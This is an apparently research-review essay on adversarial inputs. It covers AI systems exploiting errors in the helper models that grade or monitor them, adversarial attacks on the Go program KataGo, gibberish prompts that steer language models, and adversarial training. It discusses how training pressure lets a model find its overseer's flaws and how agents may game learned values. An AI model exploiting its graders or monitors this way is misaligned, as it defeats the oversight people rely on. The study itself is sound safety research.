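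One commenter doubted that developers can avoid programs that search for high-scoring plans, because planning is too useful. Another argued that an AI that doesn't maximize will lose a fair competition against one that does. TurnTrout thinks this is backwards, since a maximizer wastes effort protecting its grader from inputs that its own search finds. The second commenter pointed out that a narrower search can still go wrong. People consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults, sometimes after honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a society might need to think as much as one, and societies come across dangerous ideas quite often. TurnTrout conceded that such ideas may be more common than he had assumed.

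Another suggestion was for the agent to pick option i with probability proportional to e^(sᵢ), where sᵢ is its score, instead of always taking the option with the highest score. Whether this helps depends on how large the scoring error is. Suppose a million good options each score 1 and one terrible option mistakenly scores higher. If it scores 10, the agent picks it about 0.8% of the time. If it scores 20, the agent picks it more than 99% of the time.

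The objection most relevant to concepts is that an agent may not regard its errors as mistakes. Imagine an agent that learned to value diamonds from examples, and whose concept of a diamond also covers an easier-to-make imitation that wasn't among them. The agent avoids fooling itself, but it sees nothing wrong with the imitations, which count as diamonds by its own standard, and it fills the world with them. Turner and Baker's design helps by removing the agent's motive to look for errors, but an ordinary preference for easier ways of getting what it values would still lead it to the imitations.

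### Who has a reason to look

The general objection to this reply is that people already build searches into ordinary use. A planning program compares the predicted results of many plans and keeps the best. A company may have a model write 100 answers and show the user the one with the highest score. Training a model against a score makes high-scoring answers more common. None of these methods tries every possible input, so whether they reach the unnatural ones depends on how far each can search.

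If a model produces a certain kind of bad answer with probability q, picking the best of n answers will return one with probability at most n × q, however highly the judge scores it. For n = 100 and q = 10^−12, that is one in ten billion. Training has no such limit, because each round changes q. A kind of answer that starts at one in a trillion needs about 40 doublings to become common, provided that training rewards something similar along the way. Researchers have measured this effect on learned scores of human preferences.

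Many plans for making an AI safe use a helper model to train or check the main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares training methods. It gives subjective ratings of how able the main model would be to find and exploit the helper's errors, and how strong its incentive to do so would be.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
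|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a learned score of human judgments | Medium | High | High |
| AI helpers that assist people in judging answers | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then extended by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

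The reply about ordinary use is strongest for imitation, where training rewards a model only for matching human examples, so the model gains nothing from an error in the helper. A language model's first stage of training works this way. The website's face generator, by contrast, learned by getting past the discriminator, so it did gain from the discriminator's errors. According to the critic in the recorded conversation, a generator that trains against a fixed discriminator eventually finds a flaw in it and produces pictures that are obviously wrong to people. Imitation also reaches only about human level, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which fits Jenner and Treutlein's point about superhuman performance.

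Even inspection tools are subject to this pressure. If developers use a tool's results to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings, they are selecting systems that pass, including any that pass because the tool is wrong. Researchers unintentionally do much the same thing when they keep adjusting a model until it does well on one test set.

An adversary also undermines the assumption that p stays the same, because she needs only one input that works and can reuse it as often as she likes. FAR.AI's researchers and their colleagues showed this in 2022 with the Go program KataGo. They trained an opponent against it, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and the opponent beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. The same strategy worked against two other strong Go programs. KataGo was harder to beat when it had more time to look ahead, but the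 attack still worked when it examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay people. The opponent could make only legal moves, so every position KataGo faced was possible under the ordinary rules.

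## Whether models process unnatural prompts as they process ordinary language

People rarely encounter unnatural prompts, but the way a model handles them may reveal something about what it has learned. *Prompts have evil twins* pairs the prompt "Describe the star formation process" with a gibberish counterpart, roughly "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", that draws similar answers from Vicuna, an open language model. The gibberish could work in two quite different ways.

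The model might turn the gibberish into much the same internal activity that the English request causes, and proceed as usual from there. Its concept of star formation would then be intact, but too many strings would trigger it. Alternatively, the gibberish might push the model towards the right words through internal activity that English never causes. The output would look the same, but we would learn little from it about the concept, which may have played no part in producing the answer.

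If a wide range of inputs, including unnatural prompts, triggers a concept's usual processing, that helps people who defend models' learned concepts. Someone who can read "bread" in a badly scrawled shopping list doesn't have a strange idea of bread. If unnatural prompts instead reach the output by a separate route, both sides have a problem. Critics would lose their simplest evidence, because the string would no longer count as a case of the concept. But they could point out that the model can reach an output in ways that nobody designed and that ordinary tests never exercise.

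The distinction does not affect the strict argument from extensions, but it matters to people who identify a concept by its role, which includes what the model does after something triggers the concept.

### How closely the outputs match

In *Prompts have evil twins*, the distance between an original prompt and its gibberish twin is

average over answers d of [log P(d | original) − log P(d | gibberish)]

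where the answers are samples that the model wrote in response to the original. The distance is zero if the two prompts make every answer equally likely. For the star prompt it was 4.4. With natural logarithms, this makes a typical answer about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original, which comes to only about 4% per token over an answer of 100 tokens. GPT-4 tried to reconstruct the prompt from the same answers and suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Its distance was 16.3, or about 15% per token.

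Gibberish prompts found by search often came closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's English suggestions did, but this doesn't show that gibberish can capture the meaning better than English. GPT-4's suggestions can be inaccurate. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which drops the number and adds a garden. The gibberish version, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". Some of the surviving English probably comes from where the search started. A search that began with arbitrary tokens came closer to the original than GPT-4 did on 54% of 100 prompts, while one that began with GPT-4's own suggestion did so on 92%.

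To measure how well the strings work on other models, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the models' answers from 1 to 3. It gave the top mark to 71 of 100 answers from the Vicuna model used in the search, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The models may just pick out words like "aerate soil" and guess the rest.

### Which tokens do the work

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed such strings. They used six open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and report mainly on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. They had it continue passages of ordinary English, left out continuations that it seemed to have memorized, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations, and found 208. One contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies"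 and ends in "they", and the model continues it with "attack the body's own tissues."

They then deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation and bits of code made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that had to stay. The search always fills ten slots, even when fewer tokens would produce the same continuation, so some of the strange tokens are probably padding.

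The last token of a string could almost never be removed. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training text, but the string's last token and the continuation's first token form a pair about as common as those in normal prose. So even when the string is a jumble, the transition to the continuation usually reads like English.

To find out what the remaining tokens contribute, the researchers replaced each one in turn with 10,000 common tokens. They found two sorts:

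- **Fillers** have dozens or hundreds of substitutes, often with no shared meaning, although the continuation changes if the token is simply missing.
- **Keywords** have few substitutes, usually with related meanings. "Iran" can stand in for "Tehran", and "Irish" for "Ireland".

Changing a token sometimes changed the answer to match. Given a string containing "Phoenix", the model wrote about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", it wrote about the largest city in Canada. This suggests that the model derives some meaning from the parts of the string, as it does with a sentence, but the tendency is modest. When exactly one word of the continuation changed, the substitute token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token.

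Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran the same tests on the original English passages, which is probably their most useful experiment. They could delete 61% of the tokens, on average, without changing the continuation, sometimes leaving little more than a list of words. As before, the last token mattered most, and the rest included keywords and fillers. So the model seems to handle gibberish and English similarly, partly because it handles English more crudely than its fluent answers suggest. But the experiment only tested continuations of about eight tokens, which a few nearby words may largely determine. The answer to a hard question would presumably depend on more of the question's text.

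Token order matters for both gibberish prompts and shortened English ones. Shuffling all the tokens produced a continuation that had almost nothing in common with the original. Shuffling all but the last token changed the continuation nearly as much, so the prompts aren't just collections of keywords.

Other experiments found that gibberish prompts tend to break more easily than ordinary ones. *Prompts have evil twins* tested whether the odd-looking tokens are unnecessary by replacing single tokens with a placeholder for "unknown". This generally damaged the gibberish more than the English originals, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, also found that changing individual tokens can spoil gibberish prompts.

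Shuffling the prompts gave different results in different models. In the Pythia models, English prompts were more sensitive to word order than their gibberish counterparts in nearly all of the 100 pairs. In a Mistral model, the gibberish was usually more sensitive, and in Vicuna there was no clear difference.

An unnatural prompt's fragility doesn't show whether a model processes it as it does ordinary language. English is redundant, so a reader can often restore a missing word from its neighbours. A compact string of keywords lacks that redundancy, much like a telegram, which is easier to ruin than a letter even though both are in the same language.

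### Strings that keep the original words

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest claim that models process unnatural prompts as they process ordinary language. Their search starts from an English text with its words shuffled and exclamation marks scattered among them. It then changes tokens so that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, become more likely to translate the result back into the original text.

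They used the strings as background for questions in plain English. Some of the questions were about invented companies and people, so no model could know the answers from its training. The others were 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. These are the average scores of five models that had no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

| Questions about | English text | Shuffled words with random insertions | Gibberish from the search |
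|---|---|---|---|
| Invented companies and people | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search therefore added something that shuffled words lack, and this helped models other than the two used in the search. But the strings still contain meaningful parts of the original problems. One problem reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The gibberish version is full of code fragments and stray phrases such as "algebra dinner", but it contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, so a patient person might solve it too.

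Duan and colleagues accept that some of the original tokens inevitably survive in their strings. When they excluded those tokens from the search, the results were much worse. They also compared their strings with shortened versions of the English text that kept only its most influential tokens. Llama-3-70B solved 75% of the arithmetic problems with the search's strings and at most 28% with the shortened versions. However, in the one example they print, every shortened version omits the number 14, without which the problem can't be solved.

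Duan and colleagues also found the most direct evidence that gibberish can put a model in the same internal states as English. When they converted the activity in the middle layers into words, they saw that a model given the jumbled words "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He" had partly put them back in order, with "Brandon He sold" near the beginning. The model's representations of the gibberish and of the English original also became more alike as it read the question, most sharply when it reached the words that the question was about.

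So the model seems to reorder the gibberish when the prompt includes a related question. Duan and colleagues note that without one, it might process the gibberish quite differently from the English. They illustrate the reordering with only two examples, which show the strings after the noise was removed.

Their last piece of evidence comes from training. They took 1,000 instructions with well-written answers, replaced each instruction with gibberish, kept the English answers, and trained three models on the resulting pairs. GPT-4o then compared these models' answers with those of the same models trained on the English instructions. The models trained on gibberish won 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22% of the comparisons, an average of 49.71%, where 50% would be a draw.

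If models processed gibberish entirely separately from English, we might expect training on it to help little with following English instructions. But a model can learn a lot from the answers alone. On a second test, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training on either English or gibberish instructions, and 58.2% after training with the instructions left blank. The gap was much larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with gibberish and 63.1% with blanks, so the gibberish instructions contributed something there.

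In arithmetic, models trained on gibberish problems solved 31.8% of new gibberish problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on English problems. Reading gibberish is therefore partly a separate skill from reading English.

### Activity inside the model

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found much less in common between gibberish and English. They studied two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on the kinds of fact that Shin and colleagues had used to test AutoPrompt, and compared three types of prompt:

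- English phrasings, such as "belongs to the continent of".
- Five-token strings from AutoPrompt, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".
- Continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that the model treats like the embeddings of tokens, although they match no real token.

In OPT-1.3b, these three types of prompt produced the right answer 28.8%, 46.1% and 58.0% of the time. The researchers recorded which of the model's units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between two prompts of the same type for the same kind of fact, and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types.

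Shared wording would produce some of the overlap between English paraphrases. But AutoPrompt strings from different random starts also overlapped more with each other than with English prompts, so shared wording probably does not explain all of the overlap.

They also checked whether prompts that activate the same units give the same answers. For pairs of English prompts, the correlation between sharing active units and sharing answers was about 0.6, and it was similar for pairs of AutoPrompt strings. When an English prompt was paired with an AutoPrompt string, the correlation was 0.13 in the larger model and 0.01 in the smaller one. These low correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply decodes the gibberish into the English question.

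The researchers then picked out units that one type of prompt often activates but the others rarely do, and listed the words in ordinary text that activate those units most. For English prompts in OPT-350m, the list included "why", "does" and "really". For AutoPrompt strings, it included many programming terms, such as "iterator" and "filename". For continuous prompts, it was nearly all punctuation, code fragments and foreign characters. The researchers tentatively conclude that only natural prompts use a properly linguistic pathway.

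The method can't show that the relevant concept is missing, though. The selection discards a unit that responds to continents if both an English prompt and a gibberish one activate it, because the unit isn't typical of either. The remaining units show how the rest of the processing differs. The gibberish list also includes only four units from each model. In OPT-1.3b the gibberish units responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between types tended to be higher, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

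Kervadec and colleagues also ran the searches on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b. The resulting AutoPrompt strings had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. This is expected, since an untrained model knows no facts, but it rules out the suspicion that the strings themselves supply the answers, so in a trained model they draw on something the model learned.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as its tokens, so that the gibberish prompts would consist of real words. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search found a list that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the model's output by 16.23 on the distance measure above, while removing "Bee",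 the next most influential token, changed it by 2.75. In the English sentence, removing the full stop also had the largest effect, 14.80, but removing "Tom" had the next largest, 7.65.

Across the models, one token in a gibberish prompt usually had far more effect than the others. This token was most often punctuation, though nouns were the largest group overall. English prompts showed the same pattern. The clearest difference was that gibberish used tokens that are rarer in the training text. Melamed and colleagues suggest that some of these tokens may be under-trained, as glitch tokens are, and so give the search a stronger signal.

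Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, even when they used only a few units. But they read the activity only at the last token, and gibberish often ends in something like "?)." or "$),", so they may have learned to notice an odd ending. Such a difference is weak evidence about whether the model picked up the prompt's meaning.

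A more informative experiment compared how models process gibberish and English prompts layer by layer. At each layer, the researchers converted the activity at the last token into a prediction of the next token, as if the model stopped there, and measured how much the predictions for the two kinds of prompt differed. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In models without that training, the predictions differed more at the start and also converged late.

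The late agreement is expected, because the search selected strings whose outputs match. The gap in the middle layers is more informative, because if a model had turned the gibberish into the English request early on, we would expect its provisional predictions to stay close from then on. But the measurement doesn't capture similarity at earlier tokens, so the middle layers could still hold the same information about Tom and the grass there.

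The researchers expected gibberish to depend on a fragile set of distinctive units, so they set the most distinctive ones to zero and measured how much the ten most likely next tokens changed. Contrary to their expectation, in most layers these predictions changed about as much for English as for gibberish. This is some evidence against a special circuit for gibberish, since switching off such a circuit should affect gibberish more.

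### Prompts that read as something unrelated

A prompt can also work well while reading as text unrelated to the task. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes this about continuous prompts. People read these prompts, which consist of numbers, by finding the nearest real token to each part. The hypothesis is that for any text, some continuous prompt reads as that text and solves a given task almost as well as the best one. For example, a prompt that sorts film reviews could translate into an instruction to write a poem.

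Kervadec and colleagues summarize the evidence as confirming that the words nearest a continuous prompt are an unreliable guide to what it does, since a search can place such prompts near arbitrary text while keeping them just as effective. This finding is less relevant to gibberish strings, which must consist of real tokens and can be read directly.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, found something similar with readable English. They told a language model to write system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before a user's question, without hinting at the task. A filter rejected prompts with forbidden words, such as "equation" for mathematics. They kept the five prompts that led to the most correct answers, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. The table gives average scores on seven tests in mathematics,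 medicine, science and reasoning. PromptWizard is a program that writes prompts for a particular task.

| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

This doesn't mean the models confuse, say, medicine with poetry. The medical question is still in plain English, so the system prompt doesn't have to explain it and can only change how they approach it. The comparison with general-purpose prompts is also uneven, because the search could choose among nearly 100 candidates based on their results on similar questions.

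The prompts were also quite specific to the kind of question used to find them. OLMo solved 89.7% of mathematics problems with a prompt that Batorski and colleagues had found using such problems, but only 14.2% of the same problems with one they had found using medical questions.

The researchers also tried gibberish made mostly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable letters, with just enough English to set the format of the answer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it raised Qwen3.5-27B to 55.2%, compared with 54.4% for the readable unrelated prompts and 41.1% for the best general-purpose one. The gibberish was no help to the two smallest models, which both scored 29.3%. (The paper gives 28.9% as the best ordinary score for Llama, but its main results include one of 40.0%.)

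Gibberish did much worse than readable prompts when the goal was more specific. Readable prompts made Qwen3.5-27B always choose the first answer 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish. The readable prompts alluded to coming first, so they weren't really unrelated to the goal, and the allusion probably influenced the model. Apparently almost any text can nudge a model to answer better, but conveying a particular instruction requires meaningful words.

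### What the evidence supports

The studies disagree partly because they used different strings. Duan and colleagues' strings contain most of the original keywords, which the model can decode, and there is good evidence that it does. AutoPrompt's five-token strings give the model much less to decode, and the evidence that it processes them by a separate route is stronger. None of these studies tested whether the internal overlap falls as fewer of the original words survive.

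These studies compared overall activity, or the activity at one position, and didn't look for a particular concept. A more decisive test would find the activity that represents stars when the model reads English, then check whether "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" produces it. It would also check whether a matching prompt without the word "stars" does the same. Most of the internal measurements come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

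| Finding | Favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Strings found on one model work on others (*Prompts have evil twins*) | Wide triggers | Weakly, since surviving English words may explain it |
| Gibberish and English both depend on the last token and a few keywords (Rakotonirina and colleagues) | Wide triggers | Moderately, for short continuations |
| Gibberish breaks more easily when one token changes (*Prompts have evil twins*; Cherepanova and Zou) | Neither | A compact message would break easily on either account |
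| Models answer questions about jumbled text and partly reorder it (Duan and colleagues) | Wide triggers | Strongly for strings that keep the original words, and hardly at all for others |
| Training on gibberish instructions works about as well as on English ones (Duan and colleagues) | Wide triggers | Weakly, since blank instructions also work fairly well |
| English and AutoPrompt strings activate mostly different units (Kervadec and colleagues) | Separate route | Moderately, for two small models |
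| Simple classifiers can tell gibberish from English inside the model (Melamed and colleagues) | Separate route | Weakly, since the last token may give it away |
| Predictions diverge in the middle layers and converge late (Melamed and colleagues) | Separate route | Moderately |
| Switching off distinctive units hurts both kinds of prompt equally (Melamed and colleagues) | Wide triggers | Weakly |
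| Continuous prompts can work while reading as unrelated text (*Prompt Waywardness*) | Separate route | Strongly for continuous prompts, weakly for strings of tokens |
| Unrelated or gibberish system prompts can improve answers (Batorski and colleagues) | Wide triggers | Weakly, since the questions themselves were in plain English |

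## Whether readable-text constraints, training or scale remove the gap

In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether better machine learning would get rid of adversarial examples. Yudkowsky expected training to leave "weird squiggles" in the function a network learns, meaning special inputs outside the training data that break the labelling its developers intended. He thought more computing power alone would not remove them. He doubted that Ian Goodfellow, known for his work on adversarial examples, would find a competitive method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" before people tried to build an artificial general intelligence. He added that he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow thought he could use it.

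Christiano replied that a network probably has to be larger to classify every altered version of a photograph correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably make a network robust, given enough capacity and data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

If Christiano is right, errors under attack should keep falling as developers train larger networks on more data, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, a stronger search should find new errors after every improvement. Both could be right, because Christiano was talking about altered photographs and Yudkowsky about anything that a very capable mind could find. Neither said how large a network would have to be to settle the question, so today's experiments can favour one view but not settle the matter.

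### Putting the likelihood of the prompt back

Developers can also leave the model alone and restrict the search. Probability theory shows what a plain token search leaves out:

log P(prompt | output) = log P(output | prompt) + log P(prompt) + a constant

The left side measures how likely a given prompt is to have come before the output. Plain token search raises only the first term on the right, so it ignores how likely anyone is to write the prompt. A search that uses only a judge's score for faces likewise ignores how likely a picture is.

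A fluency constraint restores the missing term with an adjustable weight. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for prompts with the highest value of

f(prompt) + (λ/n) × log P(prompt)

where f is whatever the search is trying to raise, n is the number of tokens, and the language model itself supplies log P(prompt). With λ = 0 this is plain token search. If f is log P(output | prompt) and λ equals n, it matches the formula above exactly.

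The best weight λ varies from target to target, so the program keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ. In every round it tries new tokens in all of them and keeps the best prompt for each λ. This produces prompts ranging from readable ones with a weak effect to gibberish with a strong one.

They tried this on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using prompts of 12 tokens. When the target next word was "dog", the program rejected any prompt containing it. In ordinary passages of this length, the model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 40 on average.

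| Prompt | Average probability of each token | How likely "dog" is, compared with the likeliest other word |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 1 in 72 | 0.2 times |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 1 in 91 | 2.6 times |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 1 in 208 | 26 times |
| "canine reading Bh triv" and some code fragments | 1 in 18,840 | 101 times |

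"Animaux" is French for "animals". The second prompt is odd but within the normal range for short passages, and most people would accept "dog" as its next word. Even the gibberish contains "canine". For the target "grand", a fairly readable prompt ends "Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", presumably because "grand opening" would fit there.

### Whether readable prompts match human concepts

The same search works on parts of a model as well as on its output. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on one neuron in Pythia. High activations almost always came from phrases that introduce an example. Some prompts ended with "so for example", some with the misspelling "Exsample" and one with the Spanish "ejemplo". Others combined several such phrases, as in "ie example, if", which hardly anyone would write. People would recognise the idea in all of these prompts, so the strongest inputs exaggerate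 a familiar concept. But at lower activations the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts. Another neuron remained hard to interpret because it responded to list numbers, to words like "nodal" and to "depending".

They then picked random directions in the model's internal activity and compared the search with a scan of 100 million tokens of the model's training text. When the search could use gibberish, it found inputs that activated these directions much more strongly than the scan did. When they counted only prompts about as likely as ordinary text, the scan did slightly better. So most of the search's advantage here came from using prompts unlike ordinary text.

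*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) had more success with readable text. It used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. On about 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the fluency search reached on average 3.1 times the activation of the strongest example from a large text collection. A version in which another language model rewrote the less important tokens reached 3.8 times. However, the paper defined readable generously, allowing cross-entropies (the average of −log P per token) of up to 9 because such values had appeared in text written by people. For Pythia, 9 would be nearly five standard deviations above the average for short passages.

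Readable prompts can also correct people's idea of a feature. The strongest examples from ordinary text suggested that one feature responded to recent celebrities, but the search found prompts mentioning famous people from the past that got stronger responses. Another feature had a misleading published description and mostly responded to the number "1". In both cases the search pointed to an understandable concept, though not quite the one that the examples or the description had suggested.

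Some readable prompts work by a shortcut. In another test, the search could rewrite one sentence of a short story to make a different word likely at the end. For a story about a hiker, it wrote "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which made "injured" more likely than "triumphant". A person might have written the same. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the search had to make "rash" the likely word for experts' view of the plan, and it produced a jumble about shingles, fever and headache. The model had correctly associated shingles with a skin rash, but that meaning makes no sense in the story. Graham and colleagues checked 20 of the stories and found this kind of pun in only one. In 8 of them, the search had written the target word into the sentence.

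These shortcuts arose because the researchers set a word as the goal, and the search could reach it through any of the word's meanings. A search for outcomes that a model judges to be good might find similar shortcuts, but the experiment didn't test judgments.

### Gibberish from searches that got stuck

A fluency constraint may not make prompts easier to understand. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) added fluency penalties of four sizes to a plain token search on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to include many difficult ones. Larger penalties led to weaker activations. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches examples from ordinary text). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the scores.

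The scores rose with activation, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain search. Raters could usually understand the prompts that beat the strongest example from ordinary text. The least understandable prompts tended not to have worked very well.

Some gibberish may come from searches that stopped too early. Cardoso and colleagues found that searches from the same starting prompt often ended with very different activations. Searches that started from text the model had written beat searches from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Their own method starts from likely text and keeps several groups of candidates separate, so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. It got higher activations than plain search on 70.4% of 486 features, and its prompts received better scores.

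Anyone who takes a strange string as evidence of a strange concept therefore has to rule out a poor search. The result is limited, however, because the raters saw a description and examples of each feature, and a prompt could score 5 without being good English. Sparse autoencoders are also meant to produce features that people can interpret. And the strongest inputs to a feature could all be correct even if many weaker ones were wrong.

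In *Prompts have evil twins*, prompts were optimized to reproduce the effect of an original prompt. Adding a fluency penalty produced prompts with fewer strange tokens, but they matched the original's effect less closely.

The readability constraint changes the search, not the model, so a search without it can still find gibberish strings that work. The likelihood term also comes from a model, whose estimates of what ordinary text looks like can be wrong. When researchers rebuilt the method for a Gemma model, they found that the prompts it produced kept starting with word fragments such as " increa", because the model assigned them a high probability as openings.

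### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training changes the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a contest between two optimizers:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, which is high when the network gives the wrong answer. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. One round of training works like this:

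1. Make a small random change to the picture.
2. Repeatedly move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Whenever the total change falls outside S, pull it back to the nearest allowed one.
3. Adjust the network so that it gives the original label to the altered picture.

If the loss is small even for the worst allowed change, no allowed change fools the network. In practice, developers only know the worst change their search found. To see how reliable the search is, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at different altered pictures, but the losses were very similar. This doesn't rule out a much worse change that no such search would reach.

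On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the trained network was right 89.3% of the time under the strongest attack and 98.8% without one. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was right 45.8% of the time under attack and 87.3% without, whereas a network with ordinary training got 95.2% of unaltered photographs right. The robust network's noticeably lower accuracy on unaltered photographs matters because Yudkowsky's prediction was about a competitive method.

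Small networks that could learn to classify digits by ordinary training gave every picture the same label when they were trained against a strong attack. Larger networks did better as their size increased. Resisting the attack requires a boundary between classes that leaves room around every training picture, and this boundary has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the pictures themselves. Christiano's reply a year later fits these results well.

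### Digits that really change

Large enough changes can turn any picture into any other, so even a perfect classifier will change its answer at some point. The test is whether people change theirs at the same point. A program can't check this by itself, because people have to judge whether an altered 9 still looks like a 9.

The digit network does well by this test. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that when changes were allowed to be large enough to defeat the network, they no longer looked like random noise. Within the size limit, the most efficient way to change the network's answer was to change the digit itself. The search erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and removed the middle left of an 8 to make a 3.

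Davis thinks this and the altered animal pictures that Gaziv and colleagues showed to people suggest that developers may be able to remove the squiggles with better and perhaps more expensive methods, though he doesn't claim they already have. Some of the altered digits still contain meaningless specks, and Mądry and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use other kinds of calculation.

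Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, disagreed in a comment on Davis's post. He suspected that adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on particular features without fixing the underlying problem. One sign of that problem is that when fine detail and overall shape point to different answers, a classifier confidently picks one without detecting the conflict. He also doubted that the method could be applied to values. Developers have to specify S in advance, but an AI optimizing the world could do almost anything. They also need correct labels for the altered inputs, and for strange outcomes they could get these only by asking people.

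His own proposal is to work out how philosophical reasoning succeeds, which he calls solving metaphilosophy, and to use the answer to find errors in human values and extend those values to new situations. That is a much larger task than training a classifier, and another commenter doubted that anyone could complete it.

### Hardening a Go program

The game of Go is a useful test of Wei Dai's objection because nobody needs to ask people for labels. The rules decide who won, and a program can generate as many games as it likes by playing itself. After their successful attack on the Go program KataGo, FAR.AI's researchers and their colleagues tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

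- training on positions that people had constructed to resemble the known attack
- repeated rounds in which a new attacker trains against the program and the program then trains against that attacker
- a different network architecture

Some defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were, like the old one, cyclic attacks, named for the ring of stones they involve.

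This is probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because the conditions favoured the defence so strongly. The program was far better than any person at ordinary play, the game is narrow, and correct labels were easy to get. In the digit experiment, Mądry and colleagues could train on something close to the worst change in a small set S. An opponent in Go may use any legal strategy, and training covers only the strategies that the developers' attackers happen to find. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for more varied training and for defences that carry over efficiently from one attack to related ones.

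Christiano could answer that the programs needed more capacity and more varied opponents, and the experiments don't refute this. But the new attacks were so closely related to the old one that a person who understood it would probably have expected some of them.

### What larger image networks look at

Larger networks might also come to see things more as people do without any special training. One measure of this uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. *FlexiViT* (2022) defines shape bias as

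shape bias = 100% × (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture)

People nearly always recognize objects by shape. Older image networks mostly use texture, which fits the idea that they rely on faint patterns that people ignore. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), a standard convolutional network, the older type, which builds its answer from small local patterns, had a shape bias of 26%. A large vision transformer, which compares all the patches of a picture with each other, reached 55%.

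*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match so far to human shape bias, as well as greater robustness at larger scale. According to a passage Wei Dai quotes from the paper, the model's shape bias was 87%, compared with 96% for people.

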